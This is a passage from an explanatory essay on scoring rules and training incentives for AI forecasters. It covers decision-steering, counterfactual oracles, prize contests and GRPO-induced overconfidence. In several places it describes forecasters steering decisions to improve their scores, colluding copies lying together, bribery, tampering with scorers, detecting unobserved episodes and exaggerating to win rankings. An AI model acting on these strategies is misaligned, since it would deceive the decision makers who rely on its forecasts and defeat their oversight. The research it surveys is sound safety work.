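Chen and colleagues' remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen, and to divide each score by the probability of the option that the decision maker took. Suppose the hospital takes the better-looking option 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. An honest forecaster then expects

0.9 × (0.16 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.09 / 0.1) = 0.25.

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster's expected score is the sum of the two scores, whichever option the hospital favors. If the forecaster says 95% for patients with care instead of 20%, the hospital favors withholding care, and the expected total rises by (0.95 − 0.20)², to 0.81. The forecaster gains nothing by steering the decision, and lying worsens its expected score as much as it would on an ordinary question.

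The construction works with any strictly proper scoring rule. Chen and colleagues also prove that honesty can't be strictly best for every forecast unless every option has some chance of being chosen. If the hospital never withheld care, a forecaster would get the same score whatever it predicted for patients without care.

This method requires the decision maker to sometimes choose badly. Among 1,000 of these patients, the hospital would withhold care from 100, and about 70 more would die. If it lowered the chance of withholding care to 1%, about seven more would die, but the scores of the few untreated patients would be multiplied by 100. As the chance shrinks, the average payment to the forecaster stays the same, but the largest possible payment grows without limit. If the largest payment before scaling is $1,000 and the organizer has $50,000, each option needs at least a 2% chance of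 being chosen. A developer who trains a model this way has a similar problem, because a few rare cases carry very large rewards. As Hudson points out, very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data.

The decision maker also has to follow the announced probabilities. Chen and colleagues concede that a manager's promise to risk hiring the slower developer isn't credible, and a forecaster that has learned how managers behave could exploit this. Suppose the hospital announces a 10% chance of taking the worse-looking option but actually takes it only 1% of the time. The probabilities then no longer cancel, and the false 95% forecast improves the expected score from 0.185 under honest forecasts to 0.171. Random choice is therefore most practical when a bad option does little harm, as when choosing between two web page layouts.

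### Paying two forecasters the difference

Hudson's (2024) proposal, first released in December of that year, lets the decision maker always take the option that looks best. Two forecasters answer the same questions, and each one's payment is the difference between their scores, so that one's gain is the other's loss. Let p be the true probability under the option taken, and let r₁ and r₂ be the two forecasts. The first forecaster's expected lead in Brier score is

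[(r₂ − p)² + p(1 − p)] − [(r₁ − p)² + p(1 − p)]

which simplifies to

(r₂ − p)² − (r₁ − p)².

The term p(1 − p), which rewards a forecaster for making events more predictable, has dropped out. A more predictable outcome helps both forecasters equally. (GRPO's subtraction of the group average has much the same effect.)

In Hudson's main version, when the two forecasters disagree about an option, the hospital believes the more favorable forecast. The table shows what happens to the first forecaster if it lies.

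| First forecaster (with care, without) | Second forecaster (with care, without) | Hospital's choice | First forecaster's expected lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 90% | 20%, 90% | Care | 0 |
| 95%, 90% | 20%, 90% | Care | −0.56 |
| 20%, 10% | 20%, 90% | No care | −0.64 |
| 95%, 90% | 95%, 90% | No care | 0 |

In the last row, both forecasters lie, neither loses anything, and the patient gets no care. But either could gain 0.56 by switching to an honest report of 20%, because the hospital would believe it and give care.

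Hudson's theorem generalizes this and covers two or more forecasters who all know the true probabilities. Honest forecasts from everyone are an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own report. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes its best option and gets honest forecasts about that option. With two forecasters, this is because either can guarantee a lead of zero by matching the other, so both expect a lead of exactly zero in equilibrium. A lie about the best option, or one that led to a worse choice, would let the rival expect a lead above zero.

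The incentive to be honest is weaker for forecasts about options not taken. While the hospital gives care, a forecaster loses nothing by saying that 60% of patients would die without it. If the hospital also needs that number, it can choose at random among only the options it would be willing to take. Hudson proves that, under some conditions on the random choice, this makes honesty strictly best for those options. Unlike in Chen and colleagues' scheme, the hospital never has to risk an option it considers terrible.

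A decision maker may not want to ignore the less favorable forecast. Averaging the two also works. But the proof for averaging doesn't extend to three or more forecasters, because one honest forecaster may not be able to outweigh the rest.

Hudson also proves that only this kind of payment works. In the 2024 version, Hudson shows that any symmetric scheme with these guarantees must be zero-sum. In the 2025 version, the guarantees also require honesty to be strictly best once the decision maker has taken an option, so the payment must be the forecaster's own score minus the average of the others' scores, plus any amount that depends only on the others' reports. A developer is therefore unlikely to create this incentive by accident.

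The options also have to be specific. "Extra care" covers many treatments, and if a pessimistic forecast makes the staff choose a half-hearted one, the forecast has still influenced the outcome. The hospital can list the treatments separately, even if there are many. It can find the best of 1,024 options in ten comparisons by repeatedly splitting the list in half and comparing the halves.

#### The two training experiments

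Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks. Each network forecast the probabilities of eight outcomes for each of eight actions, given eight numbers describing the situation. A randomly generated network supplied the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences was more likely to take the actions that looked better. Hudson made each training update account for how changing the forecast would change the decision, which ordinary training doesn't do.

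In the first experiment, networks trained on the plain log score learned to influence the decision maker's choices. They became the most accurate on the actions the decision maker took, but their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. For networks trained on the difference in scores, both kinds of accuracy and the decision maker's results kept improving.

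The second experiment started with networks that had already learned to steer. Training them against an exact copy worked about as well as leaving the forecast's effect on the decision out of the updates. Training them against a slightly different version of themselves, made by randomly switching off parts of the network, reduced the steering faster and further. Hudson suspects that this led the decision maker to try a wider range of actions.

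Trained networks can therefore learn to steer decisions, at least in a toy world where the training updates reward them for it. Nobody has shown this in a language model or on real events. Hudson plots the results as curves without stating how large the differences are, so the results are better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size. The results also held with the Brier score, with averaged forecasts and with more than two competitors.

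### Rivals that know different things or cooperate

The theorem depends heavily on both forecasters knowing the same true probabilities. In *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, a longer account of the project, Hudson considers a rival that knows nothing and treats all outcomes as equally likely. In the hospital example, this rival always forecasts 50%, so its Brier score is always 0.25. Subtracting a constant from the other forecaster's score doesn't change its incentives, so it again has a reason to steer the outcome.

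Suppose the hospital averages the two forecasts. If the informed forecaster reports honestly, the averages are 35% with care and 70% without, so the hospital gives care and the informed forecaster's expected lead is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. If the informed forecaster instead reports 95% with care, the averages are 72.5% and 70%, so the hospital withholds care and the expected lead grows to 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16.

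An honest forecaster's expected lead over its rival is the square of the rival's error, here 0.3² with care and 0.4² without. A forecaster that knows more than its rival therefore gains by steering toward the option that the rival misjudges most, as the trader did who wanted the manager to hire developer A. Closely matching the two forecasters limits this gain. If the rival is never off by more than 3 percentage points, steering can gain at most 0.0009, which a model couldn't easily learn to pursue by trial and error, though it might still work out its rival's weak spots.

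Hudson spent much of the project looking for a scheme that works when each forecaster has private information, and now doubts that one exists. One difficulty is that the chosen option reveals something about what the other forecasters said.

Two copies of one model would know the same things, but they may not treat each other's forecasts as fixed. If each copy assumes the other will make the same report, it expects a difference of zero whatever it reports, so the score gives it no reason to be honest. Hudson's argument requires models that follow *causal decision theory*, meaning they consider only what their own choice would cause. Training a model to reason this way is an open problem.

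Collusion can't raise both forecasters' payments, because the payments add up to zero. But the last row of the table shows that the forecasters can lie together without lowering either payment. If both also had another goal, such as saving the hospital money, they could agree to call the care useless. Each could gain 0.56 by breaking the agreement, but that might not stop two copies of the same model that expect each other to keep it. The toy experiments can't show whether it would, because their networks couldn't reason about each other.

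The scheme doesn't cover forecasters that can do more than predict. A commenter on Hudson's account describes an election that everyone expects Bob to win, in which one forecaster bribes him to drop out and then predicts that Alice will win. If the rival forecaster had given Bob a 90% chance, the briber would gain a lead of 0.81. Hudson agrees that the bribe would benefit the forecaster but replies that a predictive model, by default, can only predict. This reply doesn't apply to an agent that can send messages and make payments.

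### A separate forecast for each response

In an October 2025 paper, Boeken and colleagues ask when conditional forecasts are enough. A conditional forecast gives one probability for each way people might respond. Climate scientists do this when they forecast temperatures under several air pollution scenarios. In the Covid-19 example, where no single forecast could be accurate, the forecaster would say that a wave is certain without social distancing and impossible with it, which stays true whatever the government decides.

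This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the responses listed. Boeken and colleagues prove that when we know only which variables can influence which, an accurate forecast is guaranteed if and only if this condition holds. The condition would fail if people who read the forecast decided on their own to stay home, because the forecast for "no distancing policy" would then partly prevent the wave it predicted.

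The hospital example shows that an accurate forecast may exist but not earn the best score. Boeken and colleagues prove that, for general ways of responding to forecasts, no ordinary scoring rule of practical interest avoids this problem. Some responses would give the forecaster a reason to misstate even the probability which the organizer does check. They offer two ways around the result.

The first rewards good outcomes. If the hospital gives the forecaster one point for each survivor, the forecaster expects 0.8 points when the hospital gives care and 0.1 when it doesn't, so it no longer has a reason to steer the hospital away from giving care. But it would expect the same 0.8 points whether it forecast a risk of death of 40% with care and 50% without, or the true 20% and 90%, because both pairs favor care. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a small reward for accuracy. This reward must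 be smaller than the difference the hospital's choice makes to the expected outcome, so that the forecaster can never gain by causing a worse decision. If the hospital adds half of (1 − Brier score), the forecaster expects 0.8 + 0.42 = 1.22 points if it is honest and 0.1 + 0.455 = 0.555 if it steers the hospital away from care.

The organizer must know in advance the smallest difference between any two options. If two treatments might differ by only one percentage point of survival, the accuracy reward must be worth less than 0.01, so a forecast off by 10 points loses less than 0.0001. This approach also requires someone to quantify what the hospital wants, which Hudson's scheme avoids. Like the bonus for a product launch, it would also reward a falsified record.

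The second way is to subtract an estimate of p(1 − p) from the Brier score, so that only the squared error remains. The organizer needs a group of n comparable events with the same forecast f. If a share s of them happens, the score is

(s − f)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The last term corrects for chance variation in s. For any group of two or more, the average score equals the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability, so an accurate forecaster expects a score of zero. If 88 of 100 patients die after a forecast of 90%, the score is 0.0004 − 0.0011 = −0.0007, which is slightly better than zero because of luck.

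This also corrects the exaggeration in the earlier example with a fixed point of 70%. The exaggerated forecast of 76.7% now has an expected score of 0.0028, compared with zero for the accurate forecast of 70%. In the hospital, honest forecasts have an expected score of zero with or without care, so steering doesn't improve the score. It doesn't worsen the score either, because no patient's outcome tests the false forecast about care. All accurate forecasts have the same expected score, so for the bank in the earlier example, 10% and 90% would score equally well.

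A bigger drawback is that subtracting p(1 − p) removes the reward for finding evidence. If a fifth of treated patients die, a forecaster that gives every patient a 20% chance of dying already expects a perfect score. Learning which patients will die would improve its average under the ordinary Brier score from 0.16 to zero, but would gain it nothing under the adjusted score. The method also needs repeated, comparable events, so it can't score a forecast of a single election.

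Conditional forecasts also have an advantage in training. If the hospital keeps retraining a model that gives a single forecast, the forecast can jump back and forth across the 70% threshold, as in the Covid-19 example. Boeken and colleagues prove that a model with a separate forecast for each response can become accurate in one round of fitting, and that further retraining doesn't change its forecasts. The proof requires that the records always include some patients for every response, so the hospital would again have to withhold care from a few. Their numerical tests use synthetic data.

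### Fines for misreporting

Chan keeps the single forecast and adds an audit that may catch a misreport. In a simple version, the chance of failing the audit is the square of the gap between the forecast and the honest probability, and failing it incurs a penalty. In the example with a 70% fixed point, the best forecast under the Brier score alone was 76.7%. A one-point penalty lowers it to 72.5%, and a five-point penalty to 70.7%.

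No fine brings the reported probability down to exactly 70%. Chan proves that the same holds for every strictly proper scoring rule and every probability other than 0%, 50% and 100%. The expected fine for a tiny exaggeration, like the penalty for inaccuracy, is smaller than the gain. In practice, an error of 0.7 points hardly matters.

Chan proposes giving the forecaster a fixed reward, minus any penalties, instead of rewarding accuracy. The forecaster's only reason to prefer one forecast to another is then the chance of failing an audit, so the honest report is best.

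The auditor has to judge what the honest probability was, which is difficult. Chan acknowledges that an inaccurate forecast may look just as plausible as an accurate one, and that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm. A developer can fine a model by subtracting points from its reward during training, but a model trained on a fixed reward minus fines would learn to predict the auditor. If the auditor thinks the chance is 60% when it is really 70%, the model earns the most by reporting 60%. It would also have no incentive to look for evidence that the auditor doesn't have, and it would gain from any explanation that made a false number look reasonable.

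### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *counterfactual oracle*, a question-answering AI that earns a score only when nobody sees its answer. After the oracle gives its forecast, a random draw decides whether people see it. Most of the time, people read the forecast and the oracle gets a reward of zero regardless of the outcome. Occasionally, in an event they call an *erasure*, the system hides the forecast, waits for the outcome, and automatically scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule.

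Since only erased forecasts can earn anything, the oracle does best by stating the probability of the event given that nobody reads the forecast. That probability doesn't depend on what the forecast says, so assumption 4 holds again whenever the oracle can earn a score. The oracle doesn't know whether its forecast will be erased, so it has to give the same answer in both cases. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows the same thing with a causal diagram, in which no path leads from the world where people read the answer to the oracle's reward.

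Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies earned fixed profits from 0 to 25. If people saw it, a company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the network's prediction. The network's error fell to zero on forecasts nobody saw, but not on published ones. For a company that would have earned 6, it learned to predict 6, and publishing that prediction raised the profit to 7.8. The only accurate published forecast would have been 10.5. The network had no incentive to push profits up or down, but its published forecasts were predictions of what companies would have earned if the forecasts had stayed hidden.

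That answer is useful if readers can work out the effect of publication, or if the effect is small. It is much less useful for making decisions. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which the oracle can learn to answer only if doctors try the treatment when the forecast is erased.

The scheme also discards most of the training data. If a developer had 320 questions a day with usable outcomes, as FutureWorld did, and erased 1% of the forecasts, the model would learn from about three a day. Collecting 1,028 scored events, the number in Ye and colleagues' training set, would take almost 11 months. If the developer erased half of the forecasts, collecting that many would take about a week, but people would never see half of the answers.

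A developer could avoid this trade-off by training on separate questions whose forecasts nobody would have read anyway. However, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* explains an advantage of choosing the training questions at random. When any question might be a training question, the model can't distinguish training questions from those whose forecasts people will read, so if it behaves well on the former, it should behave equally well on the latter. A model trained only on past or private questions might detect when people will read its forecasts.

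The automated scorer has to be secure, because a model that could tamper with it would gain from doing so. The model may also have learned to pursue something other than its score on the current question, a case the proof doesn't cover. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that counterfactual oracles are safer only to the extent that they make a model ignore the consequences of its answers, and that whether it ignores them depends on how it represents the case in which nobody reads its answers.

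The protection can fail when several oracles forecast the same thing. Suppose 20 banks each use their own oracle to forecast the same market, and each bank independently erases 1% of its forecasts. When one bank erases a forecast, there is an 83% chance that the other 19 all publish theirs. The erased forecast is then scored in a market that has reacted to very similar forecasts, so the oracles can learn from each other's influence. The banks could prevent this by using one shared random draw to decide when to erase all 20 forecasts together.

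The same problem arises if a single user asks a second oracle whenever the first one's answer is erased. The first oracle would then be forecasting a world in which somebody reads the second one's answer, so Armstrong and O'Rourke insist that the user must go without an answer.

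## Contests that pay only the top places

Assumption 5, that forecasters maximize their expected score, fails when a contest rewards only the top finishers. A forecaster then needs to beat its rivals, and exaggerating its forecast can improve its chance of doing so even though this worsens its expected score.

In an example from *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), two people forecast one event, and whoever gets the lower (better) Brier score wins the only prize. One of them believes the event has an 80% chance of happening and knows the other will say 90%.

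| First forecaster's report | Expected Brier score | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 0.160 | 20% |
| 91% | 0.172 | 80% |

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and their only rival reports 90%. If the forecaster honestly reports 80%, they win only if the event doesn't happen, because 90% scores better when it does. Reporting 91% instead makes the forecast only slightly less accurate and raises their chance of winning the prize from 20% to 80%.

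In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007), Lichtendahl and Winkler modeled forecasters who care about both their score and beating another forecaster. They proved that such forecasters should typically report probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than the ones they believe. Well-calibrated forecasters then look overconfident, although a reader who knows how much they exaggerate can correct for it.

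Some contest winners have described doing something like this. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games on Kaggle, the data science competition site. Witkowski and colleagues report that he modeled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the winner of a 2022 contest, who also tried to maximize the chance of winning and favored predictions that few competitors shared.

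### Why variable scores win prizes

Exaggeration makes a forecaster's score more variable, and a contest for the top places rewards good luck without punishing bad luck. Honest mistakes also make scores more variable. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, considers 100 questions that are all coin flips. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and gets a total Brier score of exactly 25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random has a worse expected total of 26, but beats the perfect forecaster if at least 56 of the 100 errors are toward the actual outcome. The chance of that is about 14% (Aldous's approximation gives 15%). In a large field of such people, at least one will almost certainly beat the perfect forecaster.

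Aldous also simulated 300 honest contestants answering 100 questions, with typical errors ranging from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the very best forecasters never won. The best forecasters' predictions were so similar that they all got nearly the same score, while the less accurate contestants had many separate chances to be lucky. When even the best contestants had typical errors of 10 or 15 points, better forecasters won more often. The simulation assumes that contestants make unrelated errors, which Aldous admits is unrealistic because people often share misconceptions.

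Sempere and Lawsen used a simulation to measure how much a perfect forecaster could gain by being dishonest. The forecaster competes with 30 less accurate rivals on questions about quantities, where each forecast is a whole probability distribution. With five questions, it reaches the top three 13.5% of the time if it is honest, not much more than the 9.7% it would get by luck. Distorting one forecast raises its chance to 16.2%, and distorting two raises it to 17.3%.

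After about ten questions, a contestant gains much less by distorting one forecast. But having more contestants can offset the effect of the extra questions. With 100 contestants and 30 questions, the perfect forecaster reached the top five about 10% of the time, while contestants whose distributions were centered slightly off did so about 15% of the time.

In a comparison of four kinds of forecaster in a contest with ten yes-or-no questions, the most successful were skilled people who took their forecast closest to 50% and changed it to 0% or 100% at random. Equally skilled people who answered honestly reached the top five least often.

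### Honesty in long contests

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, show that having many questions does not make honesty the best strategy in an ordinary contest, where the highest total score wins, although organizers often assume it does. A forecaster who is far ahead can gain by being too cautious.

Suppose that every event has either a 10% or a 90% chance. One forecaster knows which, and the others always forecast 50%, so they get a Brier score of 0.25 on every event. If the informed forecaster is honest, it scores 0.01 when the likelier outcome occurs and 0.81 when it doesn't, so it wins if fewer than 30% of events turn out the unlikely way. If it instead forecasts 30% for the 10% events and 70% for the 90% events, it wins if fewer than 40% do. Its expected score worsens from 0.09 to 0.13, but it is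 more likely to win.

The gain in this example is tiny, because the honest forecaster already wins more than 99.9% of the time with 32 events. But a forecaster that cares only about winning has no reason to give up even a tiny gain, so the organizer gets forecasts that are 20 points off. Adding more events doesn't bring the forecasts closer to the truth.

Monroe and colleagues also find that two forecasters will be roughly honest if they are similarly skilled and each is sufficiently unsure how their scores will compare. Each extra point then raises the chance of winning by about the same amount, so maximizing that chance is nearly the same as maximizing the expected score. A long contest can undo this by making it obvious who is better. Monroe and colleagues expect exaggeration to return when there are several strong rivals, because each forecaster has to beat the best of the others.

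Platforms may keep contests that pay only the top places partly because people believe they make forecasters honest in the long run. Witkowski and colleagues point out that one big prize is also easier to pay than many small amounts and attracts more attention, as Netflix's $1 million prize for predicting film ratings did. Monroe and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that such a contest may still find the best forecaster when the forecasts are distorted. In the meantime, they advise organizers to consider revealing less on the leaderboard, so that contestants don't know whether they are far ahead or behind.

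### Drawing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest can make honesty strictly best only if it picks its winner partly at random. Their lottery works as follows for n forecasters:

1. After an event resolves, the organizer scores each forecast as 1 minus its Brier score, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is the worst possible.
2. Each forecaster gets a chance of 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others). These chances add up to 1.
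3. The organizer draws one forecaster using these chances and gives that person a point.
4. After all the events, the person with the most points wins the prize.

A forecaster can't affect the others' scores, so it can improve its chance of a point only by improving its own expected score. Because the score is proper, it does that by reporting honestly. The subtraction comes from Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004), and Hudson's scheme of paying two forecasters the difference between their scores relies on the same idea. In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, the first forecaster now expects a 50.5% chance of winning with the honest report and 49.9% with the exaggerated one.

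The proof assumes that forecasters consider the events unrelated, so that learning how one turned out wouldn't change their forecast of another. A simpler version drops this assumption by picking one event at random and giving the whole prize to the winner of its lottery. But then even a perfect forecaster has at most a 2/n chance of the prize. Neither version works with the log score, because a score with no lower limit can produce negative chances of winning.

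The lottery only slightly favors better forecasters, so it needs a great many events to find the best one. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with one perfect forecaster among rivals who are always completely wrong. With 100 contestants, the perfect forecaster has a 2% chance of winning each point, and every rival has just under 1%. After 100 events, the perfect forecaster will have two points on average, and at least one rival will probably have four or more.

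Frongillo and colleagues prove that the number of events required with n forecasters grows roughly in proportion to n log n, whereas the original proof guaranteed success only with n² log n. With 100 forecasters, their formula gives about 440,000 events as enough to pick, with 95% probability, one whose average squared error is within 0.1 of the best. That is a loose standard, since a forecaster who is 30 percentage points off on every question has an average squared error of only 0.09.

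Their alternative is a single draw at the end, with each forecaster's chance proportional to

e^(η × total score)

where η is a small number that the organizer chooses. One forecast then changes the chance of winning by an amount nearly proportional to its score, so there is little to gain from exaggerating. A forecaster does best to stay within 4η of its true belief on every question, whatever its rivals do. With η = 0.0025, that is one percentage point.

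The number of events now grows only with log n, as it would if everyone were honest. For the same 100 forecasters and standard, the guarantee requires about 166,000 events. If everyone were honest, choosing the highest score would require at most about 1,500. In a contest with 100 questions and η = 0.0025, a forecaster whose average Brier score was 0.1 better than a rival's would be only 1.025 times as likely as that rival to win. The organizer can raise η to favor good forecasters more, but that also allows more exaggeration.

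### Sharing the prize, and the value of a title

Metaculus uses a compromise without a lottery. As Sylvain explains in *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, Metaculus adds up each forecaster's peer scores and shares the prize money in proportion to the square of the total. Forecasters with a negative total get nothing. Under the previous system, one person sometimes won more than 90% of the money.

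According to the announcement, forecasters should maximize their total score by always predicting their honest belief. That is good advice for the total, but prizes are proportional to the square of the total, which rewards risk. In the announcement's example, forecasters with totals of 1,200, 600 and 300 share $1,000, and the second gets $190. If the second forecaster could instead take an even chance of scoring 1,200 or zero, without changing the others' totals, the prize would be $485 or nothing, an average of about $242.

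Changing how the prize money is shared also doesn't remove the prestige of winning. Sempere and Lawsen warn that forecasters may still exaggerate if they value being known as the best more than the prize, and suggest keeping the winners anonymous. It would be hard to persuade AI companies to accept this, because a high place on a public leaderboard is useful advertising for them.

### Choosing a model by its rank

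A developer who keeps the best-scoring of several training runs is also holding a contest for first place. Suppose one run produces a model that correctly forecasts 50% on 100 coin-flip questions. Another 20 runs produce models whose forecasts are 10 points too high or too low at random, like those of Aldous's less accurate contestant. If their errors are unrelated, at least one of the 20 beats the accurate model about 95% of the time. With 1,000 questions, this falls to between 1% and 2%. Runs that share training data will probably make similar errors, which also weakens the effect.

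Adding questions doesn't help, however, when the answers all depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model forecasting American politics in 2025 from a date before the 2024 presidential election. Suppose the election is a toss-up, and each question has a 90% chance of a yes if the Republican wins and a 10% chance if the Democrat wins. An honest model forecasts 50% on every question and scores 0.25. A model that assumes a Republican win forecasts 90% every time. Its expected score is 0.09 if the Republican wins and 0.73 if the Democrat wins, for an average of 0.41. That average is much worse than the honest model's score, but the gambling model still beats the honest model about half the time, even with thousands of questions. If another model assumes a Democratic win, one of the two will almost always beat the honest model.

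Paleka and colleagues recommend testing models over several separate periods and changing the date from which the models forecast, so that any one election matters in only one period. With three periods that each depend on a different toss-up, the gambling model beats the honest one only if all three of its guesses are correct, which happens one time in eight. They also suggest reporting how much a model's score varies, as investors do with returns.

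There is no direct evidence that AI forecasters exaggerate to rank higher. In 2025, Paleka and colleagues thought it unclear whether models bet consistently in this way, because their answers to related questions often contradicted each other. Nor has anyone measured how often a leaderboard has put an overconfident model first. But the conditions for such exaggeration exist in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026), which lets bots enter and ranks everyone on the forecasts they have in place on January 17. A bot that guessed one major political event correctly could gain on many questions at once.

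Repeated success is better evidence of skill than a single win. Metaculus reported that the bots that placed second and fifth in its bot tournament for the last quarter of 2024 had placed second and third the quarter before. Gambling would rarely produce such a record. The AI victory in the September Metaculus Cup is weaker evidence on its own, but three AIs finished in the top five, which is less likely to be luck.

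Bot makers who copy the winners can spread a risky strategy without realizing it, because they don't see how many others tried it and lost. Metaculus used to require only prize winners to describe their methods in a survey, but now requires this of all participants in its fall bot tournament. For a developer choosing among training runs, the simplest safeguard is to score the chosen model again on new questions from a later period. If it won mainly by luck, its advantage will probably shrink or disappear.

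## Training algorithms that change what the scoring rule rewards

A contest that rewards only first place, regardless of margin, encourages forecasters to exaggerate. A common training algorithm has much the same effect on a language model, even without a contest. The developer scores every forecast with a proper scoring rule, but the algorithm rescales the scores before using them. As a result, the model no longer learns to maximize its expected score, and assumption 5 fails.

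The standard form of the training algorithm Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) pushes forecasts toward 100% for events that are more likely than not, and toward 0% for the rest. Two research teams have measured this effect in trained models. Leaving out the step that divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards prevents it.

### How GRPO rescales the scores

GRPO starts with the procedure from the first section. The model makes several forecasts for a question, a program gives each one a reward, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward to get that forecast's advantage. Standard GRPO then divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread, before updating the model.

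Subtracting the average score from each forecast's score is harmless because it doesn't change the direction of the expected update. Ye and colleagues prove that with n forecasts, it only multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/n. With 16 forecasts, the expected update is one sixteenth smaller.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes the problem. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model forecasts 70% once and 90% once. Before the division, the 90% forecast has an advantage of +0.04 if the event happens and −0.16 if it doesn't. Its average advantage is −0.02, so the model correctly learns to avoid it. But with only two forecasts, the division turns every advantage into +1 or −1, which removes any information about how much better one forecast scored than the other. The 90% forecast scores better than the 70% forecast seven times out of ten, so its average advantage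 becomes 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4.

In larger groups, the margin still has an effect, but too small a one. This table applies the division to the four forecasts from the first section's example of outcome-based training, where the true probability was also 70%.

| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it does not | Average with the division | Average without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.39 | +1.08 | −0.64 | −0.0175 |
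| 60% | −0.37 | +0.56 | −0.09 | +0.0125 |
| 70% | +0.42 | −0.06 | +0.28 | +0.0225 |
| 90% | +1.33 | −1.58 | +0.46 | −0.0175 |

Dividing the rewards by their group's standard deviation changes which forecast has the best average, from the honest one to 90%. The standard deviation in this group is 0.088 if the event happens and 0.210 if it doesn't, so the division magnifies differences in reward 2.4 times as much when the event happens. A 90% forecast is normally a bad report because of the heavy penalty for a confident mistake, and the division shrinks that penalty relative to the gains.

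### A target that moves toward certainty

Ye and colleagues derive the general result. Let q be an outcome's true probability given the evidence that the model has read, and let σ be the standard deviation of the model's rewards when that outcome occurs. In a large group, the division has the same effect on the average update as replacing each q with a probability proportional to

q / σ.

This is the outcome-weight formula for annulled questions, with 1/σ as the weight. The target stays correct only if σ, the spread of the rewards, is the same under every outcome.

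Suppose the event is a yes-or-no event and the model's forecasts cluster closely around r. Raising a forecast slightly improves its Brier score by an amount proportional to 1 − r if the event happens, and worsens it by an amount proportional to r if it doesn't. Around 70%, the rewards therefore vary 0.7/0.3 = 2.3 times as much after a no as after a yes. With these spreads, the effective target is

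qr / (qr + (1 − q)(1 − r)).

For an event with a true probability of 70%, the target moves like this:

| Forecasts cluster around | Effective target |
|---|---|
| 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 84% | 93% |
| 93% | 97% |
| 97% | 99% |

When the forecasts are at 50%, the target is correct at 70%, but by the time they reach 70%, it has moved to 84%. Each time the forecasts catch up, the target's odds grow by another factor of 7/3, so the forecasts keep rising toward 100%. Forecasts for an event with a 51% chance also rise toward 100%, but their target takes about 115 rounds to go from 50% to 99%, compared with six for the 70% event.

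Annulment is less damaging in this respect because its weights don't depend on the forecast. The best report is therefore fixed at one wrong number, such as 18% for the ceasefire. GRPO's weights depend on the model's own forecasts and change as it learns.

Switching to another proper scoring rule doesn't help. If a forecaster believes 70% and reports 70%, a tiny increase in the report must leave the expected score unchanged, or 70% wouldn't be the best report. The forecaster expects a yes seven times out of ten, so the gain after a yes must be 3/7 of the loss after a no. Every smooth strictly proper rule has this imbalance, and dividing by the spread of the scores removes it. For closely clustered forecasts, all of these rules lead to the same formula.

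What remains behaves like a reward based on the absolute, rather than squared, gap between forecast and outcome, and that rule isn't proper. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a gap of 0.42 from reporting 70% but only 0.30 from reporting 100%.

The distortion doesn't always produce overconfidence immediately. If an event has a 70% chance but the forecasts cluster around 30%, the target is 50%, which is too low but still raises the forecasts. If the forecasts are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the two standard deviations are equal and there is no distortion. Ye and colleagues show that with more than two options, the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability from one option to another.

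The division also leaves the target unchanged when the answer is certain. If q is 100%, the formula gives 100% for any value of r. Developers mostly used GRPO on math and programming problems with fixed answers, where this flaw would not show.

### What the division did to trained models

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, first tested GRPO on 10,000 invented yes-or-no questions. They divided the questions into 20 categories and gave each category a randomly chosen probability of a yes. Their model was only a table of adjustable numbers that picked a probability from 1% to 99% for each category. They rewarded it with the log score and tried four training algorithms.

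With standard GRPO, the model learned to predict 99% for every category whose true probability was above 50%, and 1% for every category below. It learned the actual probabilities when training skipped GRPO's step of dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards.

They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on data from real biology experiments. Each question asked whether turning down a certain gene would strongly affect a certain pattern of cell activity. They balanced the data so that half the answers were yes, and tested the model on genes that weren't turned down in the training data. The table shows the calibration errors.

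| Algorithm | Invented questions | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

(RLOO compares each forecast with the average of the others in its group. PPO compares it with a separate model's estimate of the expected reward. Neither divides by the spread.)

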